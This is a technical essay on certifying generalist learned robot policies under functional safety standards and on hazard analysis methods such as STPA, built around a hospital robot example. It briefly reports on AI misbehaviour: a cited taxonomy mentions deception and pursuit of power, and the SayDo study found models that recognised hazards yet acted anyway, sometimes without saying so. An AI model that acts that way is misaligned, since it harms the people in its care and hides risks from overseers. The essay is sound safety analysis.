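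TS 22440 would cover more than learned safety functions. According to the project summary in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for processes, methods and architectures in three situations: AI within a safety function, such as a learned detector that triggers the brakes; conventional safety functions, such as a hospital robot's ordinary scanner and brake, that protect people from a system using AI; and the use of AI to design, develop or verify safety functions. BSI adds that the series applies to all types of AI unless otherwise stated, with specific details on machine learning.

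Developers would use TS 22440 alongside the applicable functional safety standards. For the corridor detector, they would still derive PL d from the risk graph and calculate hardware failure rates as usual, then meet the additional requirements for the learned part. If the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps the wording of its 2025 draft, Class II software will follow this combined route.

### Arguing safety case by case

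Adler and Klaes, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, propose a different approach, developed in the ExamAI project. Developers would choose measures for the particular system and justify them in an assurance case, instead of deriving a SIL and looking up the measures for it. An assurance case is a structured argument, and a safety case is one kind of assurance case.

Adler and Klaes point out that the existing standards also contain an implicit argument for safety. An auditor can check that every required document exists, but can't check the reasoning from those documents to the conclusion that the machine is safe. This was acceptable while safety functions were simple, but it becomes a problem when a function has to interpret a complicated scene, because the people who wrote the standards didn't have such functions in mind.

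Developers have to state their assumptions in an assurance case. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works only if enough heat is visible through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. In the hospital, the same assumption could fail for a patient wrapped in a thick blanket. The supplier would state this assumption in its assurance case, and the robot manufacturer would have to ensure that it holds or pass it on to the hospital as a limit on use.

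UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that focuses on road vehicles, also relies on a safety case. Developers must address a long list of topics, and assessors check how thoroughly they have done so. Braband and Schäbe, who discuss the 2019 draft, object that it covers what to argue but not how. According to its preface, conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, gives more guidance on how to assure individual machine-learning components. For the corridor detector, the developers would start with the system's safety requirement to stop before hitting anyone. They would turn this into requirements for the network, such as how far away and in what lighting it must detect a person. Next they would define and collect the data, train the model, test it on separate data, and check that it still works once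 installed in the cart. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

AMLAS starts from a safety requirement that engineers have already assigned to the component. This suits a person detector. A generalist policy has no single such requirement, so its developers would have to repeat much of the work for each task and might reach different conclusions about the same checkpoint.

### What a safety case gives up without a level

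The required integrity level is based on the risk and set before anyone knows how well the product performs. The corridor stop has to meet PL d even if the best available detector falls far short. Without a level, the developer proposes both the claim and the evidence, and may be tempted to choose a claim that the evidence can support. The assessor can object, but has no agreed figure to cite.

Engineers also lose a common unit for combining parts. They calculate the failure rate of the corridor stop from those of the sensor, the control logic and the brake. If the sensor is a learned detector with a well-argued safety case but no failure rate, they can't complete the calculation, however reliable the brake is. The modular assurance cases that Adler and Klaes propose make it easier to check that one part's assumptions match another part's guarantees, but they don't provide a failure rate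 for the detector.

A level also sets minimum requirements. Two manufacturers who claim SIL 2 under the same standard must both follow the methods it prescribes for that level, and the level determines how independent the assessor must be. Safety cases can differ in almost everything, so a hospital comparing two robots would need an expert to read both cases. Giving up levels for safety cases would lose less if Bishop is right that following the prescribed methods doesn't reliably deliver the level's failure rate, but a level would still give buyers and assessors the same target to argue about.

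Developers can keep the integrity level and still use a safety case, which IEC accepts in its 2025 draft as a way to show that a system meets the standard. Carmakers already have a way to combine the two. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, adds AI safety requirements to the development process of ISO 26262, the standard behind the ASIL scale. The AI development cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with a safety assurance argument, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). For the hospital cart, the main claim could be that the corridor stop achieves PL d. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would then fail to meet the target, however good the rest of the argument was.

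## Which level applies when one policy does both low-risk and high-risk tasks?

When one piece of software serves several safety functions, engineers normally have to develop all of it to the highest integrity level that any of those functions needs. They may develop the less critical parts to a lower level only if they can show that those parts are independent of the critical ones. The hospital robot's three tasks need PL a, PL d and PL e. If the manufacturer relies on the checkpoint for one PL e safety function, such as continuing to support a patient who is halfway out of a chair, then under this rule it has to develop the whole checkpoint to PL e, including for handling towels.

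### The highest-level rule in three industries

According to the 61508 Association's (2023) guide for people who assess software under IEC 61508, developers must treat all of the software as safety-related if it mixes safety functions with other functions. If it contains safety functions with different safety integrity levels (SILs), they must develop all of it to the highest one. Both rules have an exception for parts with "adequate independence", but developers must justify that independence in writing.

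Suppose an ordinary hand-written program folds the towels and shares a computer with the program that stops the cart. A bug in the towel program could overwrite the stored stopping distance, or keep the processor busy for half a second while someone steps in front of the cart. Assessors therefore check whether the two programs are separated in memory, processor time, and inputs and outputs. The 2010 software part of the IEC standard includes an annex on this problem. If the programs are adequately separated, the towel program can stay at its own low level.

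In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, a requirement that serves several safety goals takes the highest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) among them, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. Parts with different ASILs may share a component if they meet the standard's criteria for coexistence. A failure in a lower-rated part must not spread to a higher-rated part and violate a safety requirement there.

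exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* distinguishes two kinds of linked failure. In a cascading failure, one part fails and makes another fail, as when the towel program overwrites the stopping distance. In a common-cause failure, a single event makes several parts fail, as when a power surge damages two computers. Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure violates a safety goal. Independence is harder to prove because it also requires that no common-cause failure violates a safety goal.

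Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, programs with different assurance levels can share a computer if they are partitioned, meaning each has its own memory and its own slots of processor time. The software that enforces the partitions needs at least the highest level of the programs it separates. Without partitions, every program needs the level set by the most severe failure that any of them could cause.

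### Why the exception doesn't fit a shared policy

A developer could point out that the tasks don't interfere with each other in one narrow sense, because a fixed checkpoint's weights don't change while the robot works. Folding towels in the morning leaves nothing behind that could affect a patient in the afternoon, especially if the model's only input is its current observations.

But the exception lets engineers develop a low-risk part less carefully, and the checkpoint has no such part because every task uses the same weights. Laundry and patient care have no memory boundary between them for an assessor to inspect, and neither has its own share of processor time.

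A single flaw can also appear in every task. Suppose the model misjudges the distance to plain white cloth. In Task A, the robot drops a towel beside the pile. In Task C, where the patient is wearing a white gown, the arm reaches a few centimetres too far and pushes against the patient's ribs. This is a common-cause failure, and separating memory or processor time would not prevent it.

The standards' methods for separation mostly address faults. ISO excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when it has no fault, from the part of ISO 26262 that covers coexistence. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which makes a similar distinction, engineers can often use technical measures to deal with common causes of hardware and software faults. When a system performs inadequately without a fault, they can reduce the influence of common factors,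 for example by using different types of sensor, but they can't eliminate it.

### How much does training for one task change the others?

Training a robot model on a new task can destroy its ability to do old ones. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, using π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion. Models that were each trained on a single task averaged 86.9 across five single-arm tasks. One model trained on the same five tasks in turn finished with an average of 31.4. It scored 85 on the last task but 0 on the second, where the dedicated model had scored 97.5.

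Mixing old recordings into the new training solved most of this problem, and the average rose to 97.2. The benefit depended on how many recordings were kept and how often they were used. With only 0.2% of the recordings kept, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 9 points on average. With more kept but used in only one training batch in 20, scores fell by about 21 points.

Compared with models trained on a single task, a model trained on all the tasks together scored 92 instead of 52 on one task, but 33 instead of 100 on another. A hospital robot's developer therefore couldn't predict whether adding laundry recordings to the training data would improve patient handling, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

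Results in simulation are more encouraging. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that two VLAs forgot almost nothing when their training included a fifth of the old data. Without old data, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 to 75 percentage points in one set of ten tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests underestimate forgetting, because the tasks resemble each other and often appear in the models' original training data.

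In the simulation study, a little retraining also brought the lost skills back, which means much of the knowledge was still in the weights. So if a developer tests a laundry checkpoint and it no longer lifts patients, that doesn't show the ability is gone.

Fine-tuning on robot data can also damage the general knowledge that a VLA inherits from its vision-language model. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes the loss as large. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that such training cut one model's score on a picture-based object-recognition test from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so a score far below chance probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers, not that it could no longer recognise objects. Mixing in an equal amount of general data didn't prevent the decline. This matters for the hospital wherever safety depends on recognising an object, such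 as a drip line caught under a blanket.

These experiments measure how well a robot completes its tasks or answers questions, not how often it would injure someone. The injury rate can change even when the average score doesn't. If patient handling succeeds 97% of the time before and after an update, the failures may have changed from stopping too early to letting go of the patient. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) checked more than 300 models against a list of criteria for industrial use, and none met its criterion that safety capabilities persist when the model is adapted.

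### Adapters, expert modules and separate checkpoints

A developer could try to create the missing boundary inside the policy. One way is to give each task an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained without changing the base model. Zhu and colleagues mention a method that does this to keep new training from overwriting old skills.

With adapters, a developer can easily prove that changing only the laundry adapter leaves the policy's behavior in Task C unchanged, because the base model and the patient adapter stay bit-for-bit identical and the same inputs still produce the same outputs. But every task uses the base model, which contains most of the weights, so the base would need PL e. The flaw with white cloth could be in the base and affect all three tasks. Freezing the base can also make the robot worse at its job. *Bring Back Language to Actions* notes that keeping the vision-language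 model fixed limits how well it can adapt to controlling a robot.

Another option is a network with several expert modules and a router that chooses between them. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) analyses a related design, in which several channels perform one function for different ranges of input. Every channel, and the part that checks them, needs the function's full assurance level. The hospital's experts would instead do different jobs, so they might qualify for different levels. The router would still need the highest level, because it could give a task involving a patient to the expert for towels. Learned routers also usually pick experts for small pieces of the input instead of whole tasks, so an expert that handles only towels may never form.

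*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides the network differently. A large module turns the images and the instruction into a summary. A small module combines this summary with sensor readings, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action. The small module is meant to be simple enough for formal proof, which is infeasible with current tools when one large network makes the safety decisions. This design suits the corridor, where the danger depends largely on distance and speed. It helps less with a patient whose knees are about to give way, unless a sensor can measure this.

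Separate checkpoints provide the clearest boundary. The hospital could run one policy for laundry, one for the corridor and one for patients, each with its own weights and, if necessary, its own computer. The policies would probably all come from the same base model, which can give them the same weaknesses. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the performance of models fine-tuned for different datasets tended to rise and fall together, depending on the foundation model they came from.

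This separation still works if both policies derive from the same model. The patient policy has to meet PL e on its own evidence, and it doesn't matter if the laundry policy has the same flaw, as long as nobody relies on the laundry policy to protect the patient. The shared origin becomes a problem when engineers want one model to back up another.

### Splitting one requirement between two elements

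Engineers who can't get one element to the required level can sometimes combine two lower-rated ones. ISO 26262 calls this decomposition. An ASIL D requirement, for example, can become two ASIL B requirements if either element can meet the original requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Under a similar rule in IEC 61508 for systematic failures, two independent elements that each qualify for SIL 2 can together support SIL 3. If the elements aren't independent enough, both keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

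The hospital might therefore want two learned detectors to watch the corridor, with the cart stopping if either detects a person. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose this kind of design for driverless freight trains. They conclude that a single learned channel can't reach SIL 3, and suggest two statistically independent channels, which could be two differently trained networks.

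The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". If each detector misses a person with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each detector misses one person in 1,000 (p) and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss about one person in a million. If the correlation (r) is 0.07, both miss about one in 14,000, which is 71 times as many. Two copies of one checkpoint that receive the same images have r = 1, so the second copy doesn't protect against errors in the model, though it would still help if one of the computers broke.

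Different training doesn't guarantee independent failures either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes networks trained with a penalty for failing on the same inputs. A correlation of 0.07 remained in one test, still too high to assume that the failures were independent.

Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Improving both detectors could therefore make each a worse check on the other, at least relative to their error rates.

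*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of software agents on whole missions. Two agents that ran on the same model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Using a model from a different vendor reduced the correlation between failures but did not eliminate it.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. At least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures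 to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A generalist policy has no full specification, so two development teams would have even more opportunity to misunderstand the same thing.

Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, and about two thirds of the possible trios had no failures. A second learned detector may be well worth installing in the corridor, but the manufacturer can't multiply the two failure rates or claim a higher level without evidence that the detectors fail independently. The case for independence is stronger when a laser scanner is paired with a camera network, because dim light or an unusual posture is less likely to make both fail.

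Gleirscher and colleagues can resolve a disagreement between models by stopping the train. In Task C, one model may select holding the patient while the other selects letting go, and neither action is always safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes the same problem for self-driving cars, which can't simply switch off a faulty function while moving.

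### Four arrangements for the hospital robot

The hospital's supplier could respond to the highest-level rule in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What the supplier must prove | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the whole policy to Task C's level | PL e work for every task and every retraining | The entire checkpoint meets PL e | A rare flaw learned from any task's data reaches the patient |
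| Use a separate policy for each risk class | Several models to train, test and maintain | Each policy meets its own level, and the right one is always in control | The robot runs the laundry policy near a patient |
| Give the policy no level and rely on separate safety functions | Extra sensors and controllers, and a slower or weaker robot | The safety functions are enough even for the policy's worst commands | The policy causes a harm that no safety function detects or can prevent |
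| Change the required level with the active task | A highly reliable way to determine the task and the situation | Protection is in place before the risk rises | The robot is still in laundry mode when a patient walks in |

Developing everything to PL e is the default. It would be expensive, but the main obstacle is that the policy would probably fall into TR 5469's Class III, so the supplier would have no recognised way to reach PL e.

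Separate policies make the laundry and corridor work much easier to approve. Storage isn't a serious problem, because three models with 7 billion weights each take up about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the robot computer that NVIDIA describes in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* has 128 gigabytes. The supplier would lose some of the benefit of shared training, although Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this benefit is uneven.

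Separating the policies narrows the hardest problem but doesn't solve it, because the patient policy still needs PL e. Separation also adds a selector, which needs PL e too, because a wrong choice could run the laundry policy during patient care. If the robot's language model makes that choice, the supplier has to show that the language model meets PL e. A physical key or a locked laundry room would be easier to assess. Some jobs don't fit one class, such as carrying clean towels down a crowded corridor to a patient who then reaches for the robot's arm.

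The third arrangement avoids the highest-level rule by giving the policy no safety function. Engineers can then use ordinary partitioning between the policy and its protection. NVIDIA's computer has a separate safety processor with its own power, clock, inputs and outputs, and can run AI and safety software in isolated virtual machines. This separation would suit the power cut-off in the laundry room and the scanner and brakes in the corridor.

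This works only for dangers that the separate functions cover. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), on safety layers for autonomous systems, notes that a layer's guarantee doesn't cover failures in functions it neither monitors nor controls. In Task C, a force limiter can't make the policy hold on to a patient who is falling. Independent protection is also rare in research on generalist robots. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* found redundant, independent safety mechanisms in only 1.54% of the models it assessed.

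Developers can't change how rigorously they trained a checkpoint after it starts running, so a policy's level can't change with the task, but the protection around the policy can. NVIDIA gives the example of a driverless forklift whose onboard sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. Cameras in the warehouse track people, and a controller switches off the forklift's own safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty. The controller switches the system back on if a worker enters or the camera images deteriorate. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

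The controller follows simple rules on the isolated safety processor, but it depends on a learned system to detect the workers. By the logic of the highest-level rule, that detection system needs the same level as the protection it can switch off. The hospital could use a similar arrangement to let the arm move faster while it folds laundry in an empty room. But a confused patient could wander in and grab the arm for support while the robot's task is still folding laundry. The supplier would therefore have to base the change on who is in the room as well as on the task, and restore the force limit before the patient is within reach.

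## How can hazards be analysed when behaviour is learned?

Engineers can grade a safety function only after someone has identified the hazard it protects against. For machinery, they look for hazards using the procedure in ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots, had six paragraphs of its own on finding hazards. The 2025 edition has a single requirement to follow ISO 12100, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

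Under ISO 12100, engineers first define the limits of the machine: its intended use, the misuse they can foresee, who will be near it, how much space it needs and how long its parts last. They then list the hazards of every task, including cleaning and repair, estimate each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they try to design the hazard away, then add guards or safety functions, and only then rely on warnings. They repeat the assessment after making changes, because these can create new hazards, such as a guard that traps a hand.

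*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends listing, for each hazard, who or what could be harmed, the conditions that trigger it, the signals that would reveal it, and how severe it could be.

A generalist policy complicates the first two steps. The hospital robot accepts any instruction that staff can put into words, so its uses have no natural limit. Even if the manufacturer limits it to three named tasks, engineers still have to list the hazards of each one. They normally do this by comparing what the machine should do at each moment with what it might do instead, but nobody has written down how the robot should move while a patient gets up.

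Learned behaviour complicates hazard identification more than the later steps of estimating and reducing risk. Engineers can estimate a risk at least roughly once they know it exists, and padding softens a collision whatever controls the arm. But *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) points out that ISO 12100 lacks guidance for intelligent collaborative robots, so engineers need other methods for finding the hazards.

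### What each method can find

If a patient's knees give way halfway through standing up with a robot arm's help, the arm may carry on with its planned movement and wrench the patient's shoulder. Whether engineers would have foreseen this depends on the hazard analysis method they used.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part could fail, what would follow, and what would prevent or reveal the failure. They would find a drifting force sensor or a slipping brake, but they would miss the wrenched shoulder, because every part worked. They could list the checkpoint as a part, but its failure mode would be "wrong movement" and the effect could be almost any accident.

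Guideword studies start from the intended process. In the best-known method, HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, analysts apply words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each step of a design. SHARD, a version for software, has five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and value. The word "late" could lead engineers to identify the wrenched shoulder, which happens because the arm responds too late to the patient's fall. Guideword studies need a description of the steps, which engineers can write for Task C but not for "tidy up the ward".

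Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by examining how a system is controlled. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that a controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Analysts ask when each controller's commands would be dangerous, even if every part works as designed. They typically find hazards such as a command that would wrench a person's shoulder.

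ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm from insufficient performance rather than from faults. A system may have a weakness that does no harm until a triggering condition exposes it. In the earlier white gown example, the weakness is that the model misjudges the distance to plain white cloth, and the gown is the triggering condition. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers change the design to address known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing.

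ISO 21448 describes a learned policy's failures better than FMEA does, but the standard applies to cars, so a robot maker can only borrow its approach. Engineers can use STPA to identify letting go too soon as dangerous, then use the ISO 21448 approach to search for the lighting, clothing or posture that makes the policy do it.

### STPA for helping a patient stand

The example analysis below is much shorter than a real one. It starts with the losses people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.

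- **Losses:** The patient or the nurse is injured (L1). The patient suffers serious distress (L2).
- **Hazards:** The arm presses harder than the patient's body can bear (H1). The patient is partly standing without enough support (H2). The robot moves a patient who isn't ready (H3).

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) gives the usual criteria for a hazard in STPA. It must be a state of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something to prevent. "The force sensor fails" is a cause and "the patient is frail" describes the environment, so neither is a hazard.

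Next, the analysts draw the control structure. The nurse gives the instruction and can press stop. A planner divides the instruction into steps, the policy turns each step into target positions for the arm, and a low-level controller drives the motors. Feedback comes from cameras, joint sensors and what the nurse sees. The patient also belongs in the diagram as a controller, because patients lean, grip, change their minds and sit down again.

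The diagram shows a gap in feedback. If the patient says "that hurts", the nurse hears it and the planner might receive it, but a policy that receives only images, joint positions and the original instruction does not.

The analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these for the policy's command to support the patient.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example in Task C | Hazard |
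|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The policy doesn't support the patient when their knees give way | H2 |
| Given when it is dangerous | The policy lifts while the patient's foot is caught behind the chair leg | H1, H3 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The policy starts lifting before the nurse has locked the wheelchair | H3 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The policy lets go once the patient is upright but not yet steady, or keeps lifting after the patient has decided to sit down | H1, H2 |

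The analysts do the same for the nurse's commands. Pressing stop is the right response to almost any problem in the laundry room, but in Task C it could leave a patient hanging from a frozen arm, or let the patient fall if the stop cuts the power and the arm sags.

None of this requires knowledge of the weights, so STPA is practical for a learned policy. The last stage, when analysts ask why an unsafe action might happen, is harder. They could read the program of a hand-written controller, but with a checkpoint they can only form hypotheses from how such models work and then test them. For Task C, plausible causes include:

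- **One-sided training data.** Sinha and colleagues observe that developers mostly collect recordings of experts succeeding. If every recording ends with a steady patient and a release, the policy has never had to respond to someone who sways.
- **Slow updates.** With the 1.6-second chunks described earlier, a knee that buckles just after a chunk begins has no effect on the policy's commands for about a second and a half.
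- **No memory.** The patient felt dizzy a minute ago but looks fine in the current image.
- **A mismatch between planner and policy.** The planner has moved on to "step back" while the arm still carries the patient's weight. Sinha and colleagues warn that such mismatches can cause unsafe behaviour that neither component would produce alone.

Finally, the analysts turn the unsafe actions into constraints. The robot must not lift until the nurse has confirmed the wheelchair brakes and the position of the patient's feet. The arm must keep supporting the patient until a sensor shows that they have carried their own weight for a set time. After a stop command, the robot must hold the patient or lower them gently, and must never remove the support. Some component must also react to a sudden increase in load before the policy's next action chunk. Engineers can then use the risk graph to assess these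 constraints like any other safety function.

Putting the constraints into the instruction instead didn't reduce the risk for the four robot policies that *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested on 97 simulated tasks. When the instruction stated exactly what the danger was and what precaution to take, the success rate fell from 34% to 22%, and the share of runs with a safety violation rose slightly, from 70% to 72%.

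### What published analyses found and missed

The closest published case to Task C is MammoBot, a research prototype with two arms that hold up a patient's upper body during a breast X-ray. Staff can't do this because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) worked with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and a spinal injuries charity to describe the procedure in eight steps. They applied SHARD's guidewords to the steps, and STPA to the actions of the radiographer and the patient.

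Many of the hazards involved no broken part. The arms might start to move before the system had confirmed the patient's posture, or the radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins. Patients might move unexpectedly or fail to mention pain. As a result, the team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. Under one new requirement, the X-ray cannot be taken until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

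The MammoBot team used STPA only for user errors and SHARD for technical problems, so it did not apply STPA to the robot's own commands. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) also used STPA only for user errors, in a study of a robot that hands over medicine. This division works better for MammoBot than it would for a generalist policy, because MammoBot follows a planned path that the operator approves in advance. The hospital's policy can show the nurse only the next chunk of actions, because it has no complete path.

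Constraints don't always carry over between similar robots either. After a fault, MammoBot's arms must go into a soft, low-force posture. This is sensible in the scenario Stefanakos and colleagues describe, because the patient stays seated in a wheelchair. In Task C, a robot following the same rule could drop a patient who is halfway up.

Senczyszyn and colleagues analysed the actions of a learned controller, using a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Since they couldn't break the network into parts, they divided the mission into phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They listed unsafe actions for obstacle avoidance and varied the conditions to see when these occurred, running 20 flights for each main scenario.

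The drone got past a single tree in still air every time, though it came closer than the permitted 25 centimetres. With three trees, it succeeded on 90% of flights. Wind of 9 metres per second reduced success with a single tree to 55%, mostly because the drone steered too weakly or too strongly. A test that only counted successful flights in calm air would have missed the close passes and the failures in wind.

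Their conclusion is less convincing. They call the drone safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, although one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. They also planned to retrain the drone but don't report whether this helped. They acknowledge that the method can't guarantee finding every way a loss could happen, and the tests cover only the conditions someone thought to vary.

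Dividing a task into phases would work for Task C, which has a clear order of approach, contact, lifting, steadying and release, but not for an instruction that nobody has anticipated.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Robotics researchers usually define physical safety as avoiding a set of dangerous states. For the corridor cart, this set could include every state in which the cart is closer to a person than its stopping distance. Engineers can measure both distances, and can sometimes prove that a controller keeps the cart out of these states.

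A semantic hazard depends on what things are and what they mean to people. If the robot gives a cup of water to a patient who must not drink before surgery, the distances, speeds and forces are the same as for any other cup and patient. Sinha and colleagues cite the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

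Semantic hazards are part of their broader classification of risks from generalist robots.

- **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation as well as the robot's state. They range from physical hazards, such as a collision, to semantic ones. Sinha and colleagues see no clear boundary between the two, but the more semantic a hazard is, the more it depends on context and the longer the harm may take to appear.
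- **Misalignment** means that the robot's behaviour goes against people's values although the user meant well. The robot may make a bad plan, carry out a good plan badly, or do something that contradicts its own stated reasoning. This category also includes frightening movements, offensive gestures and, in the longer term, deception or the pursuit of power.
- **Adversarial actors** misuse the robot or attack its training data, sensors or network connection.

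ISO 12100 deals fairly well with collisions and with misuse that engineers can foresee. Semantic hazards are harder because the list of them has no obvious end. Analysts can shorten it by looking for types of relationship, such as heat near something flammable or a patient with something they must not have, instead of individual objects, but somebody still has to think of each type.

A robot may also recognise a semantic hazard and go ahead anyway. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six general-purpose AI models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden danger, such as clearing away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models either described what a robot should do or controlled a simulated arm. Across all settings, they pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. When they acted step by step, this fell to 55%, and in 32% of the unsafe episodes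 their visible output didn't mention the hazard.

An STPA of the hospital robot therefore needs one causal scenario in which the model fails to detect that a patient is fasting, and another in which it detects this but the robot still hands over the cup. Better data or access to the patient's records might help with the first, but the second needs something that blocks the action.

### Hazards that remain after the task has succeeded

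A robot can complete the task it was given and still leave something in a dangerous state. Luo and colleagues call this a final-state hazard, and built 30 of their simulated tasks around it. In one, the robot puts a bottle on the right shelf but too close to the edge. They ran the simulation for five more seconds after each success to check whether anything slid, rolled or fell. With ordinary instructions, about 84% of the successful runs in these tasks ended in an unsafe state. The tasks were designed to include an easy but unsafe solution, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday work.

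Five seconds is enough to catch a rolling orange, but many hospital hazards take longer to cause harm. The robot might leave a walking frame where the patient will trip over it at night, or fold the call button into the bedding.

STPA can reveal such hazards only if the analysts include the relevant action. If "return the call button" isn't in the control structure, nobody will ask what happens when the robot doesn't do it. So for each task, analysts should also record what the robot leaves behind, who checks it, and when responsibility passes back to the staff.

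### Hazard lists written by language models

STPA is slow, and a generalist robot may need a new analysis for every task. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes having a language model analyse the hazards each time the robot receives a command. The model checks the task, the surroundings and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which gives 12 cells to fill. This directly addresses the open-ended task list, but the quality of the analysis then depends on the quality of the model's entries.

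*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on car-industry hazard analyses drawn from a set of 3,000. Given a few worked examples, every model scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. But none scored above 0.20 for explaining how a malfunction would lead to danger in the given traffic situation, often because they left out important context. The best model assigned the correct Automotive Safety Integrity Level in 53% of cases.

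Asking the models to reason step by step made them more likely to class a case as needing no integrity level when it did need one. The share of cases with this dangerous error rose from 15% to 41%. Newer, stronger models may do better. The test also didn't measure how well models find new hazards, because every case involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force, and the models were told this from the start.

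Hazard analyses written by language models also often contain false entries. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid in one test of model-written HAZOP studies, and that in another test experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, warn that models may cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist.

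Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and requires a model to fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots prevent a model from skipping a combination, but the model also writes the list of controllers. If it leaves out the patient, the table for Task C will look complete but have no entry for a patient who suddenly sits down.

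Experts can delete false entries from a model's list of hazards, but missing ones are harder to notice. Siddique argues that people who start from a model's list tend to search within its categories, and that they doubt their own ideas when the list omits them. Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that they would spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the list. Siddique suggests that people do their own analysis first, then either ask the model to find gaps or combine their results with a separate analysis by the model.

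### Shared blind spots

A language model used to list a robot's hazards may have been trained on much the same web data as the robot's own model. If neither has learned that a certain medicine makes people faint when they stand up, the hazard will be missing from the list and the robot won't allow for it either. Using a model from another company may not solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

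Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, found that five language models from different developers consistently gave no early warning when several sensor readings were high but each was below its own limit. They were almost perfect when a single reading exceeded its limit. The models were older and the test had only 60 scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

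The objection doesn't apply to every hazard. Alt's results suggest that models often take dangerous actions even when they can identify the danger, and a hazard list from a similar model could still help engineers prevent those accidents. A model that writes an analysis can also use patient records, incident reports and plenty of time, none of which the robot has during a movement. The hospital needs nurses, physiotherapists and patients to help identify the dangers that both models miss.

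### What an analysis can claim to have covered

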